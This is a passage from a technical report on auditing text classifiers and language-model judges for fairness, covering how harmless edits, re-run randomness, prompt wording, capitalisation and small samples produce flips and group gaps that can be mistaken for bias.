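| Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | 6.5 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| Negation | 19.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 |

According to the paper, natural, fluent rewordings generally do more damage than corruptions such as random punctuation. Part of the gap probably comes from edit size, since a new dialect can change most of a sentence while a comma changes one mark. Negation is also a different kind of test because it changed the correct sentiment in about half of the film reviews, so a model could fail on those by keeping its old answer.

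A classifier whose decisions don't change when commas are added or removed may still change them when a sentence is paraphrased. If the fairness test rewords sentences, the list of harmless edits should therefore include a paraphrase.

The results for single models are much less certain than the averages. In the film reviews, capitalisation changed 7.1% of Claude 3.5's results, with an interval of 3.5% to 13.9%, and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, with an interval of 0.2% to 5.5%. About 100 texts are barely enough to tell these two apart. The published intervals match Wilson's formula except where a model had no changes. In those cases the paper gives an interval from 0 to 0, but the upper limit should be about 3.7%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 ran at temperature 1, so their rates include some random variation between runs.

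Larger models were not always steadier. On school mathematics problems, the capitalisation edits changed 11% of results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 2% with 70 billion and 5% with 405 billion, although the intervals for the two larger models overlap.

### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Otmakhova and colleagues paid people to label the edited texts without seeing the original labels, to check whether the edits had changed the correct class. They updated the label if the class had changed, and dropped the text if the annotators found it neutral or couldn't decide. This is the most direct check available, and the annotation cost 7,233 euros.

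Purely mechanical edits need less checking. Someone can read a sample of 50 lower-cased comments in a few minutes and look for changes in meaning, such as "US" becoming "us". Typos, placeholders and paraphrases can go wrong in more ways, and many auditors will want a language model to do the first round of checking.

The test of perturber's 68 edits shows how such a check can work. The language model Llama 3.3 70B acted as the judge, deciding three times for each of 313 pairs whether the original and edited texts meant the same. The developer also measured how much each text had changed, because a judge could get a perfect record by approving edits that hardly change anything. Formatting edits, such as doubled spaces, preserved the meaning every time. Edits to words, such as typos and dropped words, scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits meant to change the content averaged 0.15, which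 suggests that the judge wasn't approving everything. The check also exposed two errors in the editing code. But the pairs came from only six original texts, so an auditor can't reuse these scores and has to repeat the check on the audit's own texts.

The result can depend heavily on which model is the judge. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had two language models judge the same edited texts. When the edit replaced neutral words in biographies of surgeons and nurses with synonyms, gpt-oss-120b accepted 97% of the edits and Qwen3-32B only 60%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.06, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all the kinds of edit, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. The stricter Qwen models often marked a synonym as making the text less fluent or changing what it was about.

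The more lenient judge, gpt-oss-120b, was closer to human opinion on whether two versions agreed in sentiment. Klein tested this on restaurant reviews for which five people had labelled the sentiment about the food and the service. gpt-oss-120b matched the majority in 92% of cases, about as often as a single human did, and Qwen3-32B matched it in 77% to 84%. But when Klein planted errors that made an opinion in a product review clearly stronger or weaker, gpt-oss-120b on its own missed 58% to 68% of them. Only 16% to 18% got past both judges.

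Requiring both judges to approve an edit raised the share of correct edits in the restaurant reviews from 83% to 94%, but it also threw out half of the correct ones. The rejected edits may not be a random sample. If a strict judge removes awkward sentences, and these flip more often, the measured flip rate will be lower than the rate for real users, who write plenty of awkward sentences. An auditor should therefore report the rate both for all edits and for the accepted ones. In Klein's study, which measured something other than flips, the filter hardly changed the results except in the restaurant reviews.

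The judges disagreed most sharply about group terms. In 762 online comments, Klein replaced words for Muslims and LGBTQ people with words for Christians and straight people. Qwen3-32B rated the toxicity as unchanged in 45% of the pairs, and gpt-oss-120b did so in essentially all of them. Whether a comment is equally toxic about another group depends partly on policy, and judges with different implicit policies will rate it differently. The people who wrote the site's rules should therefore decide such pairs.

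### When accuracy stays level

The developer of perturber tested several language models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, replacing words with similar ones, like "of" with "off". Accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 percentage points, or about ten questions, but around fifty of each model's answers changed. This would happen if, for example, a model lost thirty correct answers and gained twenty.

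Individual changes in a model's answer can be hard to justify. Asked which object is opaque, a model switched from a brick wall to stained glass windows after one space in the question was doubled. Asked which option is not a form of precipitation, a model switched from wind to snow after "of" became "off". A separate judge had rated the original and edited versions of both questions as equivalent. The developer picked these examples because the answers went from right to wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is.

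In a moderation system, each of the fifty changes would be a decision about someone's comment. If twenty of them correct earlier mistakes, that doesn't help the people who wrote the other thirty comments.

### Texts that are too easy

The choice of texts can change the flip rate as much as the choice of edits. Suppose that in the example above, 100 of the 500 comments had scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and 34 of the 40 flips after capitalisation were among these. The flip rate would then be 34% for comments near the threshold and 1.5% (6 out of 400) for the rest. An auditor who tested only clear insults and clear compliments would have reported a rate of about 1.5%, which would have made the classifier seem almost perfectly stable.

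Careful data collection can cause this by accident. Otmakhova and colleagues dropped texts that people found neutral or undecidable. This made the correct class more certain but probably also removed texts close to the threshold, so the flip rates they measured may be lower than the same models would have on unselected texts. Hand-written templates such as "I hate all IDENTITY" can have the same problem.

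A random sample of live texts avoids this problem. An auditor who wants more detail about borderline texts can include extra ones, as long as the overall rate weights each group by its share of live traffic. In the example, borderline comments make up 20% of the traffic, so the overall rate is 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 8%. Averaging two equally large samples without weighting them would give almost 18%.

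### Rewording the prompt instead of the text

With a prompted model, rewording the instructions can also flip the label. The auditor should edit the texts and the prompt in separate tests, because changing both at once makes it impossible to tell which caused a flip.

*Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) tested the layout of the prompt. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers as mainly offering a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li changed which letter went with which answer, changed the order of the lines, or asked what the paper's main contribution was not. The smallest model flipped on 10.5% to 25.4% of the papers, depending on the change, and the largest on a little over 5% on average. The reversed question is harder to read, so some of its flips may come from that difficulty rather than from the change of form.

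The rarest class, interesting hypotheses, generally flipped most often. It had only 62 papers, compared with 645 for new findings, so its flips hardly affect the overall rate. An auditor should report flip rates by class, especially when being assigned to the rare class gets a comment removed.

Li also checked whether the flips affected later research. With the original labels from the middle-sized model, technical advances had significantly fewer citations than new findings (p = 0.009). With the labels from the reversed question, the difference nearly disappeared (p = 0.69). For the smallest model, reordering the answers made a nonsignificant difference (p = 0.615) significant (p = 0.010).

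Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy even when the layout stays the same. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts for the same task, ten formal and ten conversational. GPT-4o mini and the smallest Llama 3.1 used them at temperature 0 to sort 500 questions by the type of answer required, such as a number, a person or a place. Across the prompts, accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama.

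A gap in accuracy sets a minimum for the number of flips. If one prompt's accuracy is 26 percentage points higher than another's, their labels must differ on at least 26% of the texts. Liu measured the disagreement directly by comparing every pair of prompts, which doesn't require knowing the correct labels. On average, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two prompts for about 71% of the questions, so changing the prompt's wording flipped about 29% of the labels. That is far more than the typical effect of a comma or a capital letter in FLUKE's classification tasks. One researcher wrote all 20 prompts, and labels might differ more between prompts by different people.

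Liu found the labels more stable when the models rated 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness, and suggests that factual knowledge keeps the answers stable. But Liu's main measure gives partial credit for labels that are close together on the scale. When Liu counted only identical labels, two prompts produced the same label for 46% to 71% of the statements, depending on the pair. These rates varied less between pairs than the rates for the questions did, but the labels flipped at least as often. If a site removes every post rated below a certain step on such a scale, a shift of one step can decide whether a post stays up.

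The format of worked examples can also matter. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, scores with the best and worst of 30 characters differed by 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

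The effect also appeared in classification. On Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could vary between 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, so at least 60% of its decisions changed. The task was demanding because the researchers had replaced the class names with codes like "class_00", so the model had to learn what each class meant from the examples alone and recognise where each example ended. The model may be less sensitive to the separator when the prompt uses meaningful class names.

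Stating the separator in the instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across the separators from 29.9% to 57.8% on a set of common-sense questions. Qwen2.5-7B, already at 81.7%, gained only 1.5 points. An auditor who finds that the separator has a large effect should fix the prompt and then count the flips again, because the first count came from a prompt that nobody should use.

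## How unstable decisions look like disagreement between groups

An identity swap can flip a decision for the same reasons a harmless edit can, and a prompted model's decision may flip without any edit. A short calculation shows how much disagreement to expect from instability alone.

### The expected disagreement for one text

Suppose a prompted model calls a template toxic with probability p when the slot contains one group's term and with probability q when it contains another's, and that the two runs are independent. The decisions differ if the first version comes out toxic and the second doesn't, or the other way round. The expected disagreement is therefore

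p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Running the first version twice gives two different decisions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is that version's re-run floor. The second version's floor is 2q(1 − q). As Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors*, the expected disagreement equals

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

because both expressions multiply out to p + q − 2pq. The first part is the average of the two floors. The difference between the groups adds only its square.

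If p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the model calls the second group's version toxic twice as often. The floors are 0.18 and 0.32. Their average, 0.25, plus the square of the difference between p and q, 0.01, gives an expected disagreement of 0.26. An unbiased model that called both versions toxic 15% of the time would have almost the same expected disagreement, 0.255.

An auditor who attributed the whole 26% flip rate to the group would therefore be reporting mostly noise. Calling the model fair because its flip rate is no higher than the 25% floor could also be a mistake, because the rate of toxic labels might still have doubled from 10% to 20%. Distinguishing a 26% flip rate from 25% takes about 7,400 independent pairs, even if the floor is known exactly. About 100 pairs are enough to estimate the difference between toxic-label rates of 10% and 20% to within ten percentage points, which is why tests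 that keep the direction of each flip are much more sensitive.

The flip rate works better for large effects. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.90, both floors are 0.18 and the expected disagreement is 0.82.

The auditor also has to measure the floor on both versions. In the first example, the 26% disagreement between versions is eight points above the first version's floor of 18% but six points below the second version's floor of 32%. Re-running only one version would therefore make the swap appear either to add disagreement or to reduce it, depending on which version the auditor chose.

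The same relation holds on average over a set of texts. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated it using how often a real model had answered yes in a range of yes-or-no decisions. With no group effect, the average flip rate was 7.8%. When they raised the second group's probabilities by up to ten percentage points, it rose to 12.2%, but the average of the two floors also rose to 11.5%. Most of the increase came from moving near-certain decisions closer to 50%, where they are less stable. When they raised the probability for half of the cases and lowered it for the other half, the flip rate was 11.7%, even though the changes roughly cancelled out.

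### Re-run floors in practice

Bellibatlu and colleagues built FairMedAgent, a program for testing how language models handle written medical cases. The model assesses how urgently a patient needs care, orders tests, sees the results, chooses treatment and writes up the case. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. They wrote sixteen cases and ran each ten times without changing anything, including the description of the patient.

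Ten runs of each case make 45 pairs of runs to compare for each decision. For the main model, which its host identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs gave different decisions in 374 of 4,320 pairs (8.7%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 11.7%). The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so part of that decision's instability may come from an unclear question. A text classifier could have the same problem if its prompt asks whether a comment is "inappropriate" without defining the word.

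Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs, and the other 21 produced all the disagreement. An auditor therefore can't calculate the floor from the overall rate of positive decisions. The model admitted the patient in 64% of runs. If every case had a 64% chance of admission, the floor would be 46%, but the measured floor was 14.2%.

Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The models at the two ends, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, are almost the same size, so size is a poor predictor of the floor. The floor also depends on the set of cases. An earlier measurement with only four cases put the main model's floor at 13.6%. An auditor therefore needs to measure the floor on the audit's own model and texts.

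Setting the temperature to 0 removed most of the disagreement where the researchers could control it:

| Model | Where it ran | Floor with random sampling | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | locally | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | locally | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | locally | 2.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini | locally | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | commercial service | 10.0% | 2.4% |

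The last two rows use only the fifteen cases with complete results at both settings. The model gpt-oss-20b was tested in addition to the six. Its remaining disagreement is consistent with the rounding effects that other users' requests can cause on a shared server.

Testing at temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem if the live system samples at random, because the auditor is then testing a different system. Suppose the probability of a "toxic" label is 0.49 for one group's version and 0.51 for the other's. At temperature 0 the model picks the more likely label, so this pair always flips. With random sampling, the difference between the versions adds only 0.0004 to the disagreement expected from sampling alone. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.40, the pair never flips at temperature 0, although the live system would flag the second version four times as often.

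Taking the majority decision of five runs reduced the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Majority voting can't remove the floor entirely, because when a decision's probability is near one half, the majority can still go either way however many runs are used.

The researchers also tried a small demographic comparison, with four cases and one run per version, giving 24 decisions to compare for each group. Changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, flipped six decisions. Repeating the original description flipped five, although some of those flips may have come from slightly different wording in one of the prompts. Without that repeat, the six flips could have looked like a first sign of bias. The other four demographic changes each flipped between none and four. The numbers are too small to show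 either bias or fairness.

### Identity swaps beside the floor

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency at temperature 0. They then changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 cases. They had decided in advance to treat a flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold.

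The researchers measured the re-run floor only for Gemini 3 Flash, running 500 cases twice and finding a flip rate of 0.4%. Another part of the study gives a rough floor for the other models. There, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both versions of every case and made the pronouns neutral. If this worked as intended, the two versions became identical, and any remaining flips were differences between runs.

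| Model | Flips after the gender swap | Flips with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For Gemini, nearly all the flips seem to come from the swap. For the last three models, the flip rate alone isn't evidence that gender has an effect. The comparison isn't exact, because removing the patient's age may make some cases harder to judge and so less stable.

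DeepSeek nevertheless treated the two genders differently. When its decisions flipped, it gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. With the personal details removed, the ratio was 1.00. The women were rated less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the men in about 3.8%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the flip rates, 12.0% and 11.9%, would have missed this difference. In a test with two classes, a difference of this size in every text would add only 0.2 percentage points to the expected flip rate.

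In a later study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured how often each model's answers changed when the same prompt was run again. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2. These figures alone could not rule out a bias that matters, because for a yes-or-no decision, a seven-point difference between groups in the probability of a yes, present in every text, would produce an excess of only 0.5 points. The researchers therefore also compared the average answers and found almost no differences in pain ratings, but they could not exclude modest differences in opioid decisions.

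The study also shows that an auditor can get the floor wrong by not using seeds the same way for the floor and the identity swap. Many models accept a seed, and using the same one for both versions of a case can make their answers more alike. When the researchers repeated a prompt with a different seed, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs. When they changed the patient's identity but kept the seed, it did so in only 5.7%, which makes it look as if changing the patient's race made the model steadier. When they changed both the identity and the seed, the rate was 19.3%, close to the floor.

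### More groups produce more disagreement

Many audits compare more than two groups. HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), fills templates such as "I hate IDENTITY." with terms for seven groups. Counting every template on which the seven decisions are not unanimous can make unstable decisions look like disagreement between groups.

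Suppose a model has a usual decision for each template, whichever group it mentions, and departs from it 3% of the time, independently for each version. Two versions disagree if exactly one of them departs, which has a probability of 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8%. Seven versions agree only if none departs or all do, so the probability that they are not unanimous is

1 − 0.97⁷ − 0.03⁷ = 19.2%

With the 35 terms that Garg and colleagues used in their fairness test, it would be 66%. The model is equally unstable and equally unbiased in all three audits.

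The increase is smaller if the instability is concentrated in a few texts, as it was in FairMedAgent. Suppose 88.4% of templates are completely stable and the decisions on the other 11.6% are coin tosses. Two groups still disagree on 5.8% of templates, but seven groups split on only 11.5%. An auditor therefore can't convert a two-group floor into a seven-group floor without knowing how the instability is spread across templates. It is safer to run one version of each template seven times and count how often the seven decisions are not all the same.

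Comparing every group with the same reference group can mislead in another way. If the reference version gets an unusual decision, every other group differs from it in the same direction. This looks like a consistent pattern but may come from a single decision. In the pain study by Young and Matthews, when only names indicated patients' race and sex, Gemma 3 12B rated White men's pain slightly lower on average than that of each of the seven other combinations of race and sex. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two names for White men, Greg Baker. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings for the other groups averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

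### Gaps that chance pushes above zero

Error rates have a similar problem. If two groups have the same true error rate, the difference between their sample error rates is positive about as often as negative, and averages zero. Auditors usually report the absolute difference, so positive and negative differences can't cancel out, and the average reported gap is above zero even for a fair classifier.

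Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that many common summaries of differences between groups tend to exaggerate those differences, most of all when groups have few texts. These summaries include the largest rate minus the smallest, the average distance from the mean and the variance between groups.

Suppose an audit has ten non-toxic texts per group and the classifier wrongly flags each text with a probability of 20%, whatever the group. These are the average results from chance alone:

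| Number of groups | Largest false-positive rate minus smallest | False-positive equality difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 percentage points | 0.14 |
| 7 | 33 percentage points | 0.66 |
| 35 | 49 percentage points | 3.5 |

A group gets no false positives 11% of the time and four or more 12% of the time. With seven groups, a gap of 30 or 40 points between the lowest and highest false positive rates is therefore not unusual. The equality difference grows even faster because it is a sum.

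Adding more texts reduces the gap caused by chance, but slowly. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), HateCheck has between 106 and 178 non-hateful sentences for each of its seven groups. If each group had 106 independent texts and the same 20% error rate, chance alone would still produce an average gap of 10 to 11 points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

These calculations assume that the errors for different groups are independent. Using the same templates for every group usually reduces the gaps, because a difficult template is difficult for all of them. With shared templates, a deterministic classifier that ignored the group term would produce gaps of zero.

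Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups by subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce. In the example, each group's rate has a sampling variance of 0.2 × 0.8 / 10 = 0.016, so the variance between the groups' observed rates averages 0.016 when the true variance is zero. Subtracting 0.016 removes the exaggeration on average.

Confidence intervals are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the observed data and recalculates the result. This resampling adds to the chance variation already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates, and none of the 1,000 ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups included the correct value of zero. After they corrected for both sources of variation, 99.7% did. On US census data, the ordinary intervals showed clear differences between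 races and between age groups in how often a classifier recognised high earners, but the corrected intervals included zero.

Differences between runs also produce nonzero values in measures based on scores instead of decisions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has language models answer questionnaires as simulated people and changes one detail of a person's profile, such as gender. It measures the average change in the answers relative to how much the changes vary between people. With 100 people, differences between runs alone gave this measure an average absolute value of about 0.09.

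### Classifiers that always give the same answer

A trained classifier in a fixed set-up normally has a re-run floor of zero, so p and q in the formula are each 0 or 1. Every flip after an identity swap is then a real effect of the edit, but the change of group may not have caused it.

Suppose harmless changes to a template's punctuation and wording spread its toxicity score evenly between 0.44 and 0.54, whichever group the text mentions. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier calls 40% of the variants toxic. If an auditor picks one variant at random for each of two groups, the two decisions will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48). The edit floor for this template is therefore 48%, even though the classifier is deterministic and unbiased.

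The formula therefore applies if p and q are the shares of harmless variants that the classifier calls toxic, but only if the auditor picks the two variants independently. An ordinary identity swap keeps the rest of the sentence the same, so a comma that makes the classifier call both groups' versions toxic appears in both and doesn't create a disagreement. As a result, the two decisions tend to agree more often than the formula predicts, and a floor estimated from independently reworded sentences would be too high.

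The swap must also change the text about as much as the harmless edits do. In the constructed audit of 500 comments, lower-casing the first letter flipped 1.5% of decisions and capitalising everything flipped 8.0%. Neither rate is automatically the right floor for replacing "gay" with "straight". Yang and colleagues dealt with this by matching the size of their paraphrases to that of the gender swap, which is the idea behind a control edit.

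Even a classifier that never reacted to harmless edits could show a gap by chance if the groups had different texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise in a model's answers from noise in the choice of questions. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, this isn't good evidence that the second is better, because such scores typically vary by about five from one set of questions to another. Likewise, if a classifier gets 50 of 100 texts about one group right and 52 of 100 texts about another, this isn't good evidence that it is more accurate for the second group.

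Retraining can also change a classifier's decisions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) treats a trained classifier as one of many that could have resulted from different samples of the same data. Each may classify a text the same way every time, yet differently from the others. A gap between groups found in one version may therefore shrink or reverse after retraining, even if nobody has tried to fix it.

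### When a swap also changes a capital letter

Random flips partly cancel out when an auditor compares the average rates of two groups, but the effect of a difference in surface form that always accompanies one group does not.

English capitalises some group names, such as "Muslim" and "Asian", but not others, such as "gay" and "women". Of the seven groups in HateCheck (women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants), only "Muslims" is capitalised in the middle of a sentence. Replacing "immigrants" with "Muslims" in "I hate immigrants." therefore changes both the group and the capitalisation.

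Suppose a capital letter mid-sentence makes a classifier miss an extra 2% of toxic sentences. Its false-negative rate would then be about two percentage points higher for "Muslims" than for "immigrants", even if it otherwise treated the groups identically. Adding templates would make the mistake more convincing. With 10,000 independent templates, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 1.7 to 2.3 points. Repeating the runs or taking a majority vote wouldn't remove the difference either, because the capital letter is there every time.

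The same effect could hide a bias. If the classifier flagged non-toxic sentences about Muslims 2% more often because of the group, and the capital letter made it flag them 2% less often, the audit would find no difference.

This is an inference from English spelling and the effects of case on tokens. HateCheck doesn't separate the two influences. The effect may be negligible for many classifiers. It disappears if the system lowercases its input, and it should be smaller when the group term comes first, since both "Muslims are..." and "Immigrants are..." begin with a capital.

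Capitalisation also depends on the language and the writer. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) lists Muslims as "Moslims" in Dutch but "musulmans" in French and "musulmani" in Italian, and Jews as "Żydzi" in Polish but "judíos" in Spanish. In English, HateCheck uses "black people", while the pain study by Young and Matthews uses "Black woman". Two audits could therefore reach different results about the same group partly because they capitalise its name differently.

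Features other than capitalization can also change along with the group. In an early design for FairMedAgent, Bellibatlu and colleagues added the phrase "with limited English proficiency" only to descriptions of patients it applied to. Those descriptions were longer than all the others, so a flipped decision could have come from the extra words. In the final design, every description includes either "full English" or "limited English". This equalizes the word count, but the words still differ in how common they are and how a tokenizer splits them.

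## How rewording a fairness test changes its verdict

Even a fairness test with no stray capital letters depends on how its sentences are worded. An auditor could use either "Maria feels angry" or "Maria's mood is angry", since both give a sentiment classifier much the same information. One way to check whether the wording affects the result is to rewrite the templates without changing their meaning, fill them with the same names and group terms, and run the fairness measure again.

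The auditor then checks whether the same group still does worse, whether the gap is about as large, and whether the classifiers rank in the same order. A result can pass one check and fail another. Someone choosing between two classifiers needs the ranking to hold, while someone deciding whether to fix one cares more about the direction and size of its gap.

Finding a gap in the same direction with two or three wordings is weak evidence of bias. If a classifier has no real bias and each wording independently produces a small gap in a random direction, the gaps from three wordings will all be in the same direction one time in four, and those from five wordings one time in sixteen.

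*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that using a language model to reword test sentences can bring the model's own biases into the test. The researchers kept the test sentences the same and varied only the surrounding prompt, in 54 ways. This avoids the risk, but it can't show whether the result depends on the sentences themselves.

### Rewriting the templates by hand

In 2022, Seshadri and colleagues rewrote templates from earlier fairness tests by hand. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, swapped in synonyms, or added words or an exclamation mark. A small group of specialists voted on which versions to keep. The researchers then ran the old and new templates through RoBERTa models they had trained for each task.

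One sentiment test had seven original templates, such as "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION", filled with male or female terms. In six of the seven, the model gave the male versions significantly more positive scores. Of the 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different verdict from their originals. Nine of these lost a significant male advantage, three gained one, and one switched to a significant female advantage.

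A small change in the scores can change whether a result is significant, so the nine lost advantages are weaker evidence of instability than the one reversal. The verdict was also much more stable for some templates than for others. Two of the original templates had six rewordings each, and all twelve gave the same verdict as their original.

In the toxicity test, 43 rewordings of five templates lowered the false-positive equality difference from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised the false-negative equality difference from 1.22 to 2.77. The same classifier therefore looked fairer on the first measure and less fair on the second. These results mostly reflect a single template, "NAME is a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY", which supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences.

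Rewording the template "Being IDENTITY is ADJECTIVE" lowered the false-positive difference from 3.71 to 1.66 and raised the false-negative difference from 1.91 to 3.42. An auditor using the original wording would have concluded that the main problem was uneven false alarms, while one using the new wordings would have concluded that the classifier missed toxic comments more often for some groups than for others. The published figures are averages over the rewordings, so they don't isolate the effect of the exclamation mark.

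The clearest reversal came in a test of inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). A pair might be "A doctor bought a car" and "A woman bought a car". The correct answer is always "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. The model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often for female words than for male ones when the sentences were active, but 17.5 points more often when they were passive ("A car was bought by a woman"). An auditor who used only active sentences would therefore have reported the opposite gender bias from one who used only passive sentences.

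Some of the rewordings also change the meaning. For example, "NAME has the qualities of a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY" doesn't quite claim that the person belongs to the group. The researchers required the new templates to convey only a similar meaning, and a stricter selection might have produced fewer changes in the test results.

### Rewording the question for newer models

With a prompted model, the auditor also needs to measure how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run again, as a baseline for comparison. *BiAxisBias* (2026) reports such a baseline. In that study, eight language models chose between two options for each of 200 statements, with the question worded in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording led to a different choice.

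To keep the number of attempts equal, the researchers compared three wordings with three identical calls on a subset of 320 combinations. The choice changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when the same call was repeated. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording could therefore have been variation between runs.

Each model's overall bias score still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings. The ranking of the models mostly held, and most of the changes were in the middle, where scores are probably close.

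Rankings were less stable in *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes in Bangladesh with questions in English and Bangla. When the context didn't contain the answer, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three prompt wordings. All the models' scores stayed positive, so they leaned towards stereotyped answers under every wording. But in Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another. Part of that change may have come from the software used to run the model, which also differed between most runs.

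A similar pattern appears inside language models. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures how clearly a model's internal representations separate demographic groups. Paraphrasing the templates roughly halved the measured separation, but the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable. A fairness test with very regular sentences may therefore show the correct direction of a difference between groups but exaggerate its size.

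When a rewording changes the verdict, the original template may have been faulty. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines models that rate other models' answers. On one set of ethical questions, five of them scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with the first template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with a template whose instruction matched the task. A bias measured with the first template could largely reflect poor performance caused by the mismatched instruction. Auditors should therefore report accuracy for each wording as well as the gap between groups.

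Rewording can also make it more obvious that a prompt is part of a fairness test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss found that prompts that drew attention to the test or to gender changed the measured gender bias.

The check becomes much harder to interpret if the new prompt asks for a different kind of text. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had Qwen2.5-7B write about Christian and Muslim men and women and counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords. In the worst-affected group, the rate was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a personnel memo. If the limit were 5%, the same model would fail the story audit and pass the memo audit. But stories tend to include descriptions of character that memos don't, so the gap reflects different uses of the model. Across re-runs of one fixed set of prompts with different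 seeds, the worst group's rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%.

### Typos that turn neutral verdicts into biased ones

Auditors often use a language model to judge whether a text is biased, but that model is itself a text classifier, and its decisions can be unstable too. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how typos, slang and missing punctuation in the text affect the model's judgments.

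Ryu and colleagues' benchmark, FABLE, has 3,822 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to questions that invite a stereotype. One question is about two employees working a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon. The context doesn't identify that person, and the question is who lacked the stamina. Four judges read each response and decided whether it supported one named person, the other or neither. The researchers count a decision for either person as biased and "neither" as neutral.

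They then edited the responses in five ways. One condition added typos, one added informal spelling and fillers such as "lol", and another replaced those fillers with particles such as "lah" from Singaporean English. A fourth removed punctuation and capitals, and the fifth combined typos, informal spelling and the loss of punctuation and capitals. The table gives the results at the strength that the researchers consider closest to real user text. The last two columns count changes after typos:

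| Judge | Flips, punctuation and case | Flips, typos | Flips, combined | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 112 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.3% | 10.7% | 12.3% | 240 | 2 |

The flip rates also include changes from one person to the other. For Llama, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by 120 to 1. Typos changed about 11% of its neutral decisions and 0.1% of its biased ones, so a larger number of neutral decisions doesn't explain the imbalance.

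The overall bias score changed much less than one might expect from the ratio, because most decisions stayed the same. Adding typos raised the share of responses judged to be biased by 6.2 percentage points for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen, 0.6 for Gemma and 0.2 for GPT-5.4. An auditor using one of the steadier judges could usually ignore such a small change.

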